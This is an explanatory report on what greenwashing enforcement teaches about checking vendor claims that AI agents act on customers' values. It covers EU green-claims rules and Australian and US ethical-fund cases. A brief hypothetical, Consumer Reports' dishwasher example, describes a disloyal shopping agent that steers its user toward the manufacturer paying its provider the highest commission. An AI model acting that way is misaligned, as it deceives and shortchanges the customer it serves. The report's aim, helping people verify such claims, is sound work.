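# Lessons from greenwashing enforcement for verifying claims that AI systems follow customer values

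## Greenwashing, value-washing and why buyers cannot check for themselves

Greenwashing is misleading people into thinking that a product, or the company behind it, is better for the environment than it is. *Beware corporate 'machinewashing' of AI*, by Obradovich, Powers and colleagues, recounts how fossil fuel companies and other polluters answered their critics in the late 1960s and early 1970s with large advertising campaigns in which they posed as friends of the earth. The environmentalist Jay Westerveld coined the term in 1986 to describe hotels that saved money on laundry by leaving cards in rooms asking guests to reuse their towels for the sake of the environment.

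Sellers can greenwash without lying outright. *Towards Climate Awareness in NLP Research* (2022) quotes the marketing firm TerraChoice on one common form, in which a seller calls a product green because of a few attributes and ignores the rest. The blog post *Beware safety-washing* describes a similar practice in animal welfare, "humanewashing", where sellers put a picture of a rustic farm on a carton of eggs from an industrial shed. The post quotes a food-marketing survey in which animal-welfare and "natural" claims on packaging made over half of consumers more inclined to buy.

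Sellers of software that shops, invests or votes for people can now promise that it will act on the customer's own values. Value-washing means claiming that an AI agent acts on a customer's values when the claim is false or the vendor lacks adequate evidence for it. This is a working definition, since writers on AI have not settled on a meaning for the term. Two related terms are "safety-washing", which is overstating how safe a company's AI is or how much the company cares about safety, and "machinewashing", which is a technology company's campaign to reassure the public about its good intentions. Both concern the company's own virtue, whereas value-washing concerns the customer's values, which differ from one customer to the next. Value-washing is also broader than greenwashing in the everyday sense, which suggests cynicism, because it includes vendors who sincerely believe the claim but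 never tested it.

### What an agent does, and how a customer's values reach it

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for someone, such as buying, booking or investing, rather than only answering questions. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law in the UK, explains in *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) that an agent given a goal in ordinary language may break it into subtasks, fetch data from other services, act (for instance by making a payment) and store a memory of the interaction for next time. The paper, published in March 2026, described consumer agents as still being narrow applications that took simple actions once the user had confirmed them. In May, the brokerage Robinhood began letting customers' agents buy things on its credit card (Roberts, *Robinhood launches agentic trading, announces credit card for AI agents*, 2026). By 24 November,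 Meta had launched a personal agent, Muse, in the UK, and the CMA (2026) expected similar products in the coming months.

A customer might want nothing made with forced labour, prefer union-made goods, and be willing to pay up to 10% more for them. A written list of such exclusions, preferences, priorities and limits is a value specification. An agent can receive it in four ways.

The simplest way for customers to tell a product their values is through a settings page. Veebs, a grocery app, checks brands against a user's "personal Values settings" and suggests replacements for the ones that fail. Gloo, an American technology company that serves churches and other religious organisations, shapes its chat service's answers by the user's profile and "selected faith alignment". Neither product buys anything. Settings leave a clear record of what the user chose, but users can choose only from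 the options the vendor offers.

A customer can also write an instruction. On the American investing platform Public, users describe a strategy in plain English and the system asks about whatever is missing. If a user wants to "buy the dip" on technology stocks, for example, the system asks which stocks, how big a fall counts as a dip, which account to use and how much money to commit (Public, 2026). Nothing runs until the user has approved the full plan. An instruction to avoid companies that treat their workers badly would need similar questions, but they would be much harder to answer because no price feed shows when a company starts doing so.

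Institutions often have a policy document already. The start-up Proxywise AI works on proxy voting, in which investors vote on company resolutions without attending the meeting. Koster, Kaltenböck and Bos explain in *Building a Policy-First System for Proxy Voting and Governance Analysis* how its system turns a client's written voting policy into categories, criteria, thresholds and exceptions, and passes an item to a human when the policy is ambiguous or there is too little information. Two early pilots in 2026 ran alongside the clients' existing process. The system's recommendations could favour shareholder proposals more than the client's past votes did, often because the policy was worded so generally. The company treats this as a bias and corrects it with examples and back-testing, but the voting record isn't obviously a better guide than the policy to what the institution values.

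The remaining method is to infer values from past behaviour. The trading platform eToro's assistant, according to FX News Group's *eToro relaunches AI investing companion Tori*, remembers a user's portfolio, interests, earlier conversations and patterns of activity. Inference requires the least effort from the customer, but it also leaves the least to check. A shopping history reflects income, habit and what the shop had in stock as well as values. Unless the vendor writes down the inferred values and shows them to the customer, there is no specification to judge decisions against.

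Direct promises that an agent will act on a customer's values still seem to be rare, and the closest examples mostly come from conversational products that take no actions. In March 2026 Gloo announced a developer platform that would make AI "better aligned with the specific worldviews of mission-driven organizations", with agentic services to follow later in the year. In *The Platform Built for Developers Who Care*, Skytland, a Gloo vice president, asks developers to imagine AI that "actually reflected your values". The firmest promise about an agent that does act is on Public's help page *Agents*, which states that the agent follows the approved plan "exactly — nothing more, nothing less".

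However, Public's promise is about instructions, and it is narrower than it sounds. The company says the conversation used to build the plan is not deterministic, so the same request might produce different plans. Its small print also makes users solely responsible for verifying their instructions.

Large buyers rely on value claims too. According to *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), companies are marketing "value-aligned" AI to governments around the world, and one parliament based its choice on Anthropic's claim that its Constitutional AI is value-aligned. Constitutional AI trains a model on a written list of principles. If the developer wrote the list, the claim could be true and still be little evidence that the model would respect the parliament's own values.

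### Claims about ability and claims about loyalty

Regulators and lawyers have so far worried mostly about a different kind of exaggeration, called "AI washing". Axios's *The dangers of "AI washing"* (2019) applied the term to products sold as artificial intelligence that ran on simple statistics or hidden human workers. It now covers any company that overstates its use of AI or what its AI can do. The financial payoff can be large. In Fortune (2026), a sustainability scholar described how shares in the shoe company Allbirds rose 600% after it vaguely announced a pivot to AI.

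Agent washing is the more specific version. In *Agent Washing*, Chandrasekhar, Pedersen and colleagues use the term for calling ordinary automation "agentic", overstating an agent's autonomy, reliability or effect on the business, and failing to disclose its risks. They expect these claims to get companies into more trouble than vague talk of AI, because the claims are easier to test. If a company says that its agent "reviews contracts" or "executes trades", an outsider can compare that with what the software does, how often it fails and how much of the work people do.

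All of these are claims about capability, and an agent can have every advertised capability and still serve somebody else. Consumer Reports' *Defining 'Loyalty' for AI Agents* gives the example of Bob, who asks his agent for the best dishwasher for his needs and budget. A loyal agent compares machines by Bob's criteria, while a disloyal one favours the manufacturer that pays its provider the highest commission, so Bob gets a working dishwasher that is probably not the best one for him. The CMA's *Agentic AI and consumers* also lists the risk that an agent is not a "faithful servant". Some vendors already compete by claiming loyalty. According to AdExchanger's *Wizard Commerce Launches An AI Shopping Agent* (2026), the shopping agent Wizard offers "unbiased" recommendations and shopping that is "truly consumer-first".

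Serving a customer's interests can conflict with following the customer's values. If Bob refuses to buy from a certain manufacturer, an agent that finds him an excellent, heavily discounted dishwasher from that manufacturer has found a good deal but violated his specification. So testing whether agents find good deals or resist commissions would not show whether they follow values. Capability failures also tend to be easier to notice. A customer can tell when the dishwasher never arrives, but has no comparable sign that an agent has ignored a value.

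### Credence goods

Economists sort goods by when the buyer can judge them. A shopper can judge the colour of a shirt before paying and the taste of a soup afterwards. With a credence good, a term Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced in 1973, the buyer cannot judge the quality even after use. For example, a car owner can tell that a repaired car runs, but never learns whether it needed the new part. Goods sold on environmental or ethical claims are mostly credence goods too, since an egg from a caged hen looks much like any other egg. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (2026) attributes both greenwashing and AI washing to the fact that companies know more than outsiders, who cannot easily verify what they are told.

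An agent that promises to act on a customer's values is a credence good in two ways. The customer cannot tell whether the coffee the agent bought came from a farm without child labour, and also cannot tell whether the agent looked into this or which better options it passed over. A record of the agent's actions only partly solves this. The brokerage Public gives users a running log of everything their agent evaluates and does, so they can check whether it bought shares after a 3% fall, but not whether the company pays its workers fairly.

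The essay *Agentic Shopping Makes Conscious Consumerism Actually Work* describes a more hopeful possibility, in which agents read detailed records that people would never read themselves. The records would cover the individual chicken behind a chicken breast, from hatchery to slaughter, with auditable video to back them up. Such records would solve much of the problem with the coffee, but the customer would still be taking the vendor's word that the agent had read them and given them the right weight.

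Some buyers can check these claims more easily than others. In proxy voting, the policy, the company filings and the votes are all open to inspection, so, as Koster and colleagues point out, an institution can compare the system's recommendations with disclosed outcomes. Someone buying groceries lacks the data and the time to make a similar check.

False claims also harm people who never believed them. Suppose buyers would pay an extra £10 a month for an agent that applies their values, and that doing this properly costs the vendor £6 a month per customer. Buyers who cannot tell true claims from false ones will pay only for the average, so if a share *q* of the claims is true, the premium is £10 × *q*. An honest vendor covers its costs only while *q* is at least 0.6, but a vendor that makes the claim and does nothing collects the same premium without the extra cost. If half the claims are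 true, the premium is £5, and the honest vendor loses £1 a month on every customer. Some honest vendors then leave or stop doing the work, which lowers *q* and the premium and leads more of them to do the same. George Akerlof made this argument about used cars in 1970. Real markets don't follow it exactly, because some vendors would do the work at a loss and reputation also matters. But the predicted decline in effort fits the complaint in *Beware safety-washing* that a company has less reason to work at being green or humane if it can get the credit anyway.

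### Who polices these claims

If buyers cannot check these claims, someone else must, and regulators can start under existing law. The CMA has said that ordinary consumer law covers personal AI agents. DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint publication in October 2026 by the CMA and the UK's financial, data protection and communications regulators, sets out how existing rules apply. In the United States, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission has taken the similar position that companies are responsible for what their agents do, as Zweifel-Keegan reports in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*.

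| Body | What it polices | Main powers |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC), US | Deceptive claims in most trades | Investigates, sues and issues binding orders; can fine mainly for breaches of an existing order or rule |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), US | Claims to investors, including those of funds and advisers | Brings fraud and disclosure cases; obtains civil penalties |
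| Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) | Claims about financial products | Issues infringement notices; asks courts for civil penalties |
| Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) | Claims about most other goods and services | Can demand a seller's evidence; asks courts for penalties |
| CMA, UK | Unfair and misleading commercial practices | Can itself fine a company up to 10% of global turnover |
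| Advertising Standards Authority, UK | Advertisements | Tells advertisers to change or withdraw them and publishes its rulings; cannot fine |
| National authorities, EU | Unfair commercial practices, under national versions of EU law | Order companies to stop; most can fine, with powers that vary by country |
| National Advertising Division (NAD), US | National advertising, as an industry self-regulator | Recommends changes; no legal force, but can refer a case to the FTC |

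An act of 2024 gave the CMA the power to impose fines without first going to court. Ashurst's *Free agent?* notes that this power covers misleading practices whether people or AI agents carry them out. In the US, Fleischaker observes in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (2026) that many of the FTC's latest AI-washing cases concern claims made to other businesses rather than consumers, and that the agency has also charged vendors that supplied others with deceptive marketing material. Both points matter for products like Gloo's, which organisations buy and then build into services for their own members.

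Regulators and legislators have four tools. The oldest is the ban on misleading claims, which requires an authority to show that a claim is likely to mislead. Proving this can be slow and expensive for a credence good, because the authority may know little more than the buyer.

A substantiation duty shifts the burden to the seller, who must hold adequate evidence for a factual claim when making it. A regulator can win by showing that the evidence was missing, without proving the claim false. This is already routine in advertising. Protzmann's *AI Washing and the Law* describes how the NAD faulted Microsoft for productivity claims about its Copilot assistant that rested on users' perceptions rather than objective data.

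Disclosure duties oblige a seller to publish set information whether or not anyone has complained. Since 2021, fund managers in the EU have had to explain how a fund that promotes environmental or social characteristics meets them. Labels reserve a word or mark for products that meet published criteria, so the buyer only has to recognise the label. Since September 2026, the EU has required sustainability labels to be based on a certification scheme or come from a public authority.

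The ban and the substantiation duty already apply to vendors' claims about their agents. There do not yet seem to be any disclosure duties or official labels specifically for claims about an agent's values.

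## Working out what the claim promises

A regulator has to decide what a claim means before it can judge whether the claim is true. Advertising claims can usually be read in more than one way, and much greenwashing relies on the difference between a claim's literal meaning and what shoppers understand by it.

### How regulators read an advertisement

Regulators and courts judge an advertisement by its net impression, which is what an ordinary buyer understands from the whole advertisement, whatever its literal wording. EU law calls this buyer the "average consumer", who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. A court can decide what such a person would expect without commissioning a survey, according to the European Commission's *Questions & Answers* (2026), a guide to the EU's new rules on green claims. An advertisement can mislead through its presentation even if every statement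 in it is correct.

An advertiser makes an express claim in words. An implied claim is one that buyers infer from the pictures, colours, product name or setting. The European Commission gives rainforests, animals and green backgrounds as examples, and a product name containing "eco" can be a claim even when the company owns the trade mark. Context matters, so the word "blue" in a company's name isn't an environmental claim if buyers wouldn't connect it with the environment.

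The ACCC's case against Clorox Australia depended on the meaning of "ocean". Clorox sold Glad kitchen and rubbish bags labelled "50% Ocean Plastic Recycled", in packaging that showed waves. About half the plastic was recycled, but it came from communities in Indonesia up to 50 kilometres inland. Smaller text on the back called the material "ocean bound". In 2025 the Federal Court of Australia found the labels misleading because shoppers would have thought the plastic came out of the sea.

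Sellers can use small print to explain a headline claim, but not to contradict it. The European Commission wants the explanation of a green claim to appear clearly and prominently beside it, and advises sellers who have no room for an explanation not to make the claim. Germany's Federal Court of Justice took a similar view in 2024 in a case about the sweet maker Katjes, which had advertised in a grocery trade paper that it had made all its products "climate neutral" since 2021. Its factories still produced emissions, and the company was paying for climate projects elsewhere. A lower court had accepted the advertisement, reasoning that trade readers understood the term and could find the details online. The Federal Court disagreed because "climate neutral" can mean cutting emissions or compensating for them, which are not equivalent, and the advertisement itself has to make clear which one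 the seller means. On that reasoning, a vendor could not advertise an agent as acting on customers' values and then explain in its terms of service that customers must check every purchase themselves.

Some claims are too vague or too obviously exaggerated for anyone to rely on. Lawyers call these puffery, and sellers don't have to prove them. "The best coffee in the world" is puffery, while "grown without pesticides" is a factual claim. Many slogans fall in between, and advertisers accused of greenwashing often argue that theirs was only puffery. In the UK in 2023, Lufthansa argued that its poster slogan "Connecting the world. Protecting its future" was open to interpretation and that nobody would read it as an absolute promise. The Advertising Standards Authority ruled against the airline. It said people would take the slogan to mean that Lufthansa had already taken significant steps to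 make its business harmless to the environment, but many of the measures the airline cited would deliver results only years or decades later.

Context can also turn puffery into a factual claim. In 2000, a US appeals court held that Papa John's slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was puffery on its own, but became a factual claim once the company ran it alongside advertisements comparing its sauce and dough with Pizza Hut's. A vendor that put "acts on your values" on a billboard might be able to defend it as puffery. That defence would be much weaker if the same words appeared above a settings page where customers tick "no animal testing", because the vendor would have asked for a specific value and told customers that the agent will act on it.

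### What the EU now bans outright

Arguing about net impression case by case is slow, and the EU has decided that authorities should not have to do it for some kinds of green wording. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/825* (2024), usually called the Empowering Consumers for the Green Transition Directive, has applied since 27 September 2026. It adds several practices to the EU's blacklist of practices that are illegal whatever their effect on buyers, and others to the list of practices that are illegal only if they are likely to change an average consumer's decision.

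Generic environmental claims are now on the blacklist. These are spoken or written claims such as "green", "eco-friendly" or "climate friendly" that the seller does not specify on the same medium. A seller can still use one if it can demonstrate "recognised excellent environmental performance", for example by meeting the criteria of the official EU Ecolabel, and if that performance is relevant to the claim. A seller can't rely on an Ecolabel to call a product "biodegradable" if the label's criteria for that kind of product don't cover biodegradability. The other way to comply is to be specific. "Climate-friendly packaging" is generic, but a seller may state that all the energy used to make the packaging came from renewable sources, if this is true and not otherwise misleading.

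The blacklist also includes claims that a product is climate neutral, or better than neutral, if they rest on offsets, meaning payments for emission cuts or tree planting outside the product's own supply chain. An airline can't call a flight climate neutral on the grounds that it paid for a reforestation project, but it can still advertise the project if the advertising isn't misleading. The ban applies to products, and the European Commission confirms that offset claims about a whole company fall under the ordinary rules. A separate ban covers claims about a whole product or business that are true of only a part, such as "made with recycled material" on goods where only the packaging is recycled.

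Promises about future environmental performance are still assessed case by case. A company that promises to be carbon neutral by 2040, for example, needs public commitments and a detailed, realistic plan with measurable targets, deadlines and resources. An independent expert must check progress regularly, and consumers must be able to see the findings. The directive doesn't define "regularly", but the European Commission suggests every year or two. The company can provide the plan through a QR code, so the rules on where the details go are looser than for generic claims.

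Value claims could have the same faults. A vendor might advertise an agent as acting on customers' values when it checks only their grocery purchases against those values. Or it might let the agent buy an animal-tested product and make up for it with a donation to an animal shelter. The bans cover only environmental claims, so they wouldn't apply to a slogan about values in general. Authorities would have to rely on the older rules against misleading consumers, which cover the results a buyer can expect from a product. The directive has also added products' social characteristics to those rules, and the European Parliament and Council count animal welfare among these characteristics.

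Another addition covers services that compare products and give consumers information about their environmental or social characteristics. Such a service must explain its method, identify the products and suppliers it compares, and describe how it keeps the information up to date. An agent that shows a customer three shampoos and marks one as free of animal testing appears to fall under this rule. An agent that buys a shampoo without showing the options has also compared products, but it may not have given the customer any information about them, so its vendor could argue that the rule does not apply. The wording seems to leave room for a vendor to escape the duty by telling the customer less, which would be a perverse result.

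The directive also covers only what businesses tell consumers. A platform sold to organisations, like Gloo's, would mostly fall outside it, though *What to know about the EU's updated anti-greenwashing law* (Clancy, 2026) reports that Belgium and Germany also scrutinise claims made to other businesses.

Member states had until 27 March 2026 to write the directive into national law. On 28 May the Commission opened proceedings against 20 of the 27 for missing the deadline. ESG Today's *EU Commission Warns 20 Member States Over Failure to Implement Anti-Greenwashing Rules* lists Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Czechia, Estonia, Finland, France, Greece, Hungary, Latvia, Luxembourg, Malta, the Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Slovenia, Spain and Sweden. Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands published their laws between June and August, but the law firm Linklaters found that France,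 Portugal and Spain still had none on 28 September, the day after the rules were due to apply. Another firm, CMS (2026), also listed Bulgaria, Czechia, Poland, Romania, Slovenia and Sweden as not having implemented the directive, though its list is not fully reliable because it includes Luxembourg and the Netherlands. A directive does not bind companies until a state has turned it into national law, so authorities in the late countries could use only the older, general ban on misleading practices.

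### A shopping agent that "acts on your values"

Suppose a vendor advertises a household shopping agent that "acts on your values". Ruth, a customer, tells the agent that she excludes products tested on animals and will pay up to 10% more to avoid them. The slogan is about as generic as "eco-friendly" by the EU's standards for green claims. Anyone testing it would first have to break it into parts.

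| Part of the claim | What the slogan leaves open | An answer that someone could check |
|---|---|---|
| Whose values | Ruth's own, or a default list that the vendor wrote | The exclusions and limits that Ruth entered |
| How the vendor records them | A settings page, a chat, or a guess from past orders | A dated specification that Ruth has approved and can download |
| Which actions | Recommending, buying, reordering, replacing items that are out of stock | Every purchase, including reorders and replacements |
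| Coverage | All relevant orders, or only those with data to hand | Every order for toiletries and cleaning products |
| Violation rate | Any figure at all | Fewer than 1 order in 200 |
| Missing-information rule | Accept the product, reject it or ask | Ask Ruth |
| Conflict with price | Pay any premium, or none | Pay up to 10% more than the cheapest comparable product, and ask above that |
| Conflict with the vendor's revenue | Whether a commission can tip the choice | Commissions have no effect on the choice |
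| Time | Today, or after some future update | Orders from July to September 2026 |

Ruth's own instruction is also ambiguous. Suppose the cheapest washing-up liquid costs £2.00 and comes from a brand that tests on animals, while the cheapest one from a brand that doesn't costs £2.30, or 15% more. If Ruth meant a strict exclusion with a spending limit, the agent should buy neither. If she meant a preference worth 10% to her, it should buy the £2.00 one. The vendor could claim afterwards that either choice followed her values, so it has to settle the point with her beforehand. The limit could also apply to each item or to the whole basket. On a £50 basket it would be £5, enough to cover a large premium on a single bottle.

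"Tested on animals" needs a definition too. It could refer to the finished product, its ingredients or anything else the parent company sells, and some companies test only because a foreign government requires it. The simplest solution is an outside list, such as the brands approved by Leaping Bunny, a certification programme for cosmetics and household products made without new animal tests. Ruth might prefer a stricter or looser standard, but she and the vendor would be using the same one.

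Coverage and violation rate have to appear together, because a vendor can make either look good by neglecting the other. Imagine 1,000 orders from customers with Ruth's exclusion, of which 400 are for products where animal testing is an issue. The agent checks 300 of the 400 and gets 3 wrong. It buys the other 100 without checking, and 30 of those turn out to be tested on animals. Coverage is 75%, and the violation rate over the relevant orders is

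(3 + 30) / 400 = 8.25%

The vendor could still advertise a violation rate of 1% by counting only the orders that the agent checked. It could also advertise a diluted rate of 3.3% by including the 600 orders for bread, light bulbs and so on.

The law can also make an agent look better than it is. The EU has banned the sale of newly animal-tested cosmetics since 2013, although companies still test some ingredients under chemical safety rules. An agent that checked nothing would therefore do fairly well at avoiding animal-tested shampoo there, so its record on cleaning products would be more informative. Under the directive, sellers also may no longer present something the law requires of every product in a category as a special feature of their own.

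With these points settled, the vendor could replace its slogan with a claim that someone could prove false:

> If you exclude products tested on animals, our agent buys toiletries and cleaning products only from brands on the current Leaping Bunny list. If that would cost over 10% more than the cheapest comparable product, or if the agent cannot confirm a brand's status, it asks you before buying. Commissions never affect its choice. From July to September 2026, it broke these rules in fewer than 1 in 200 such orders, including reorders and replacements.

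An auditor could draw a sample of orders, look up the brands and compare the prices. One bad order would not refute the claim, but a rate clearly above 1 in 200 would. The vendor could instead write:

> Our agent shops in the spirit of what matters to you.

No purchase could contradict this wording, so a vendor with a poor agent would prefer it. The EU's ban on generic claims covers only environmental ones, so an authority would have to show that the wording misled customers. That might not be hard if the same page invited customers to list their exclusions.

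The precise version is also much too long for a banner. According to Clancy, companies adapting to the new EU rules have struggled to shorten a fully evidenced claim for a headline or a small package. A vendor could use a short headline such as "avoids animal-tested cleaning products" and put the conditions directly beneath it. This headline promises much less than "acts on your values", but it is closer to what the agent does.

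### When the value itself is in dispute

Vendors might object that none of this is a matter of fact, because people disagree about values. Some people think animal testing is wrong and others think it is necessary, and on this view a consumer regulator should not decide between them.

A verifier can check a claim to follow a stated specification without taking a side on the value behind it, even if that value is controversial. A defender of animal testing could check as well as an opponent whether the agent bought a bottle from a brand that Ruth had excluded. American law on kosher food developed along these lines. New York used to define kosher food by Orthodox Jewish requirements, but in 2002 a federal appeals court struck the rules down because they involved the state in religious doctrine. In 2004 the state replaced them with a law that requires sellers who call food kosher to disclose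 who certified it. Inspectors can check the disclosure without deciding what kosher means.

This reply depends on the specification being clear enough to tell when the agent has violated it. Suppose Ruth adds that she wants to buy from companies that treat people fairly. Two careful assessors might review 100 of her purchases and disagree about whether 20 of them meet that standard. A vendor's claim of a 1% violation rate would then mean very little, because the result would depend far more on the assessor than on the agent.

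The vendor can make "fairly" more precise by using, for example, the working conditions that the European Parliament and Council mention as social characteristics, which include adequate wages, safe workplaces and dialogue with workers. But each added criterion reflects the vendor's idea of fairness as much as Ruth's. Showing her the list and letting her change it would help, though many people will approve such a list without reading it. The agent could then meet every criterion without acting on her values, so the vendor could honestly claim only that it follows the fairness criteria she approved. A regulator could still act if the vendor had no criteria, or if the agent bought something unfair by any definition, such as goods made with forced labour, but it could do little about the cases in between.

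EU legislators faced the same difficulty with words like "responsible" and "conscious". Under the directive, a seller can't justify these words by environmental performance alone, because they also refer to social matters. But the directive sets no standard for how much social performance would be enough.

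## Checking that the promised screening exists

Once a vendor has said precisely what its agent does, an outsider can check whether the vendor has a process for doing it. This is easier than judging the agent's decisions, because a process produces documents, data contracts and logs. The closest precedents are investment products sold as following the buyer's ethics or faith. Their buyers accept a list of exclusions, such as tobacco or gambling, and let someone else choose the investments, much as Ruth lets an agent do her shopping.

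Six such cases from Australia and the US led to a judgment or a settlement between 2022 and 2024, and some of their findings are better established than others. Mercer, an Australian pension provider, admitted everything. Vanguard Australia admitted most of the case against it and won the main point it contested. Active Super, another Australian pension fund, contested its case at trial. The American firms WisdomTree, Inspire and Wahed settled with the SEC without admitting or denying its findings, so no court has tested those findings.

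### How much of the fund went through the screen

Vanguard Australia launched its Ethically Conscious Global Aggregate Bond Index Fund in August 2018. In the press release, Vanguard promised to exclude bonds linked to fossil fuel reserves, alcohol, tobacco, gambling, weapons, nuclear power and adult entertainment, for investors who wanted to "reflect their values in their investment holdings". Vanguard did none of the screening itself. Bloomberg built an index for the fund to follow, and the research firm MSCI checked the bond issuers for Bloomberg. By early 2021 the fund held about A$1.1 billion for 959 investors.

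ASIC used its legal powers to make Vanguard hand over data on the fund's holdings. The judge set out the figures for 12 February 2021 in the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Vanguard Investments Australia Ltd* (2024):

| Type of bond | Value (A$ million) | Unscreened (A$ million) | Unscreened share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasuries (national governments) | 597.8 | 597.8 | 100% |
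| Corporate | 206.6 | 13.3 | 6% |
| Government-related | 148.7 | 83.9 | 56% |
| Securitised (backed by pools of loans) | 135.1 | 110.3 | 82% |
| Total | 1,088.2 | 805.2 | 74% |

Coverage was therefore 26% by value but 54% by number of bonds, because the unscreened holdings were larger on average. Most of the unscreened money was in treasuries, and it isn't obvious how to screen those, since governments don't usually run the kinds of business that screens exclude, such as gambling. But the industry body that Vanguard had asked to certify the fund thought investors would expect some test, such as whether a country had signed the nuclear non-proliferation treaty.

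Whether the unscreened 74% broke a promise depended on where an investor had read it. Vanguard admitted that its press release, an interview and a presentation falsely implied that every bond was screened. Its website and formal disclosure documents said instead that the index excluded "companies" with significant business in the listed industries. ASIC argued unsuccessfully that ordinary readers would take this to cover all the bonds. The judge thought the documents were clear enough because they named governments among the issuers and then applied the screen to companies. ASIC had to pay Vanguard's costs for that hearing. The penalty rests on conduct that Vanguard had admitted, as Gilbert + Tobin's *Largest greenwashing penalty so far of $12.9m imposed on Vanguard* points out.

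The shortfall was much smaller when measured against the narrower promise. The figures in the Federal Court of Australia's later penalty judgment, *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Vanguard Investments Australia Ltd (No 2)* (2024), suggest that bonds from unscreened companies made up only about 2% of the fund. Vanguard still admitted that the formal documents were misleading because they presented the fund as ethically conscious when MSCI had not researched a large part of it.

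The number of proven violations was small too. Of the fund's 4,485 bonds, at least 23, from 12 issuers, broke its criteria. A regulator that looked only for bad holdings might have thought the fund was following its criteria well.

### Data that could not support the promise

Screens usually depend on data the seller buys from a supplier, which can cover less than the seller advertises. WisdomTree told investors in three funds that it excluded companies involved in fossil fuels or tobacco "regardless of revenue measures". The SEC's *In the Matter of WisdomTree Asset Management, Inc* (2024) compares that promise with the data the firm bought. WisdomTree's main supplier divided fossil fuels among five data sets. The firm bought the ones on thermal coal, oil sands and Arctic exploration, but not the one on shale or the general one on oil and gas.

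Shortly before the launch in March 2020, WisdomTree noticed that some fossil fuel companies were getting through the screening. It added a second supplier's list of energy companies, but that supplier classified companies by their main business and put gas distributors under utilities. The funds later held several gas distributors and a railway that carried coal and crude oil.

WisdomTree's model also treated companies that its main supplier had not researched as eligible unless the second supplier's list flagged them. Vanguard's index had a similar rule. Bloomberg told Vanguard in 2019 that issuers without an MSCI rating could stay in the index, and that they were usually private companies with little public information. InvestorDaily's *ASIC wins greenwashing civil penalty against Vanguard* quotes Vanguard's later acknowledgement that it had not explained this properly. Under such a rule,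 a company can stay in an ethical fund by publishing very little about itself.

WisdomTree's tobacco screen is close to a natural experiment on how much the data matters. Its data supplier originally ignored shops that earned less than 10% of their revenue from tobacco, and later attempts to include them missed some. In June 2020 the supplier announced it was adding manual checks. At the next quarterly rebalancing, in September, WisdomTree's model marked 35 positions for sale, most of which the funds had held since March. WisdomTree's promise had not changed, and the SEC attributes the sales to the better data.

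Mercer's own exclusion rules were weaker than the ones it advertised. It promised in a video that its seven "Sustainable Plus" pension options "will not invest in alcohol, gambling and carbon intensive fossil fuels". According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Mercer Superannuation (Australia) Limited* (2024), some of the exclusions applied only above a revenue threshold, such as 5% from thermal coal, and some types of asset had no such exclusions. Six of the seven options held companies that the video had ruled out. Together they held 15 fossil fuel companies, 15 alcohol companies and 19 gambling companies, though many of the holdings were worth only tens or hundreds of dollars. A revenue threshold is a reasonable way to run a screen, since almost every supermarket sells alcohol, but Mercer had advertised an absolute exclusion.

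For Vanguard's index, MSCI also grouped companies that shared a stock exchange code, researched only the one with the most debt in each group, and applied the result to all the others. An agent could easily do the same by looking up a parent company once and giving all its brands the same answer.

### Who applied the rules, and how

Inspire Investing sells funds that it calls "biblically responsible". It told investors that it removed any company with "any degree of participation in" a list of activities that included alcohol, gambling, abortion and support for LGBT causes. It described its method as objective and scientifically rigorous, and said that software analysed public data on each company's products, policies and donations.

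The SEC's *In the Matter of Inspire Investing, LLC* (2024) describes a much more modest process, in which a small staff did the research by hand, mostly by comparing company names with the donor and sponsor lists of well-known national organisations. They did not usually research individual companies. As a result, Inspire excluded some companies for making a donation or sponsoring an event while its funds held others that had supported the same or similar causes. The SEC compared Inspire's decisions with each other and with Inspire's own list, so it did not have to decide what the Bible requires of investors.

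Active Super's case depended partly on whether lotteries count as gambling. The fund's 2021 report listed gambling under the heading "No way", yet the fund directly owned shares in Jumbo Interactive, which sells lottery tickets online. Its trustee argued that people associate the harms of gambling with casinos, slot machines and betting sites, not with lottery tickets. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v LGSS Pty Ltd* (2024), the judge consulted a dictionary and held that an ordinary member of the fund would count lotteries as gambling. The trustee could have avoided the dispute by publishing a definition of gambling that excluded lotteries, though some members might then have left the fund.

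ASIC also listed seven gambling companies that Active Super held through pooled funds, mostly through one fund that tracked the 200 companies in Australia's main share index. A shopping agent has the same problem with a gift hamper, because it can check the hamper's brand without checking its contents.

Wahed is the closest of the six to an AI agent because it is a robo-adviser, which uses software to invest clients' money with little human involvement. It promised to follow Shari'ah, or Islamic law, which rules out earnings from alcohol, pork, gambling and interest, among other things. An outside firm periodically reviewed the investments, but the SEC's *In the Matter of Wahed Invest LLC* (2022) found that Wahed had no written procedure for keeping them compliant. Wahed also sent every client an annual report on "purification", the part of the client's income that should go to charity because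 it came from a forbidden source, but had no written procedure for calculating it. The SEC faulted Wahed for lacking procedures to support what it told clients, and made no finding that any investment broke Islamic law.

Wahed also said that it regularly rebalanced clients' portfolios, a promise that was simpler to check. It even advertised "Zero Rebalancing Fees", but it did no rebalancing from at least September 2018 to July 2019.

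In July 2019 Wahed launched its own fund. It sold clients' individual shares and put over $13 million of their money into the fund as starting capital. This helped Wahed attract other investors and brought it extra fees from some clients, but it disclosed the conflict of interest only afterwards, in a revised brochure. The fund tracked a Shari'ah index, so the clients' money may well have stayed within their religious rules. A verifier has to check for conflicts of interest separately, because a firm can screen investments properly and still use customers' money to benefit itself.

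A written procedure is not enough either. Mercer had two checklists for marketing material, one of which included a check that every claim had reasonable grounds. It could not find a completed copy of either checklist for any of the five statements in the case. Lawyers and compliance staff had reviewed drafts of the statements without raising concerns.

### Gaps that staff already knew about

The emails in the Vanguard case show how long a known gap in screening can last. On 31 July 2018, MSCI told a senior product manager that the screens did not apply to treasuries or securitised bonds. Three weeks later, the certifying body reported that the disclosure document described the fund inaccurately, and estimated that the screen covered only 15–16% of it. A Vanguard analyst replied that the figure was 48%, which was also wrong. On 30 August, Vanguard issued the press release that implied complete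 screening.

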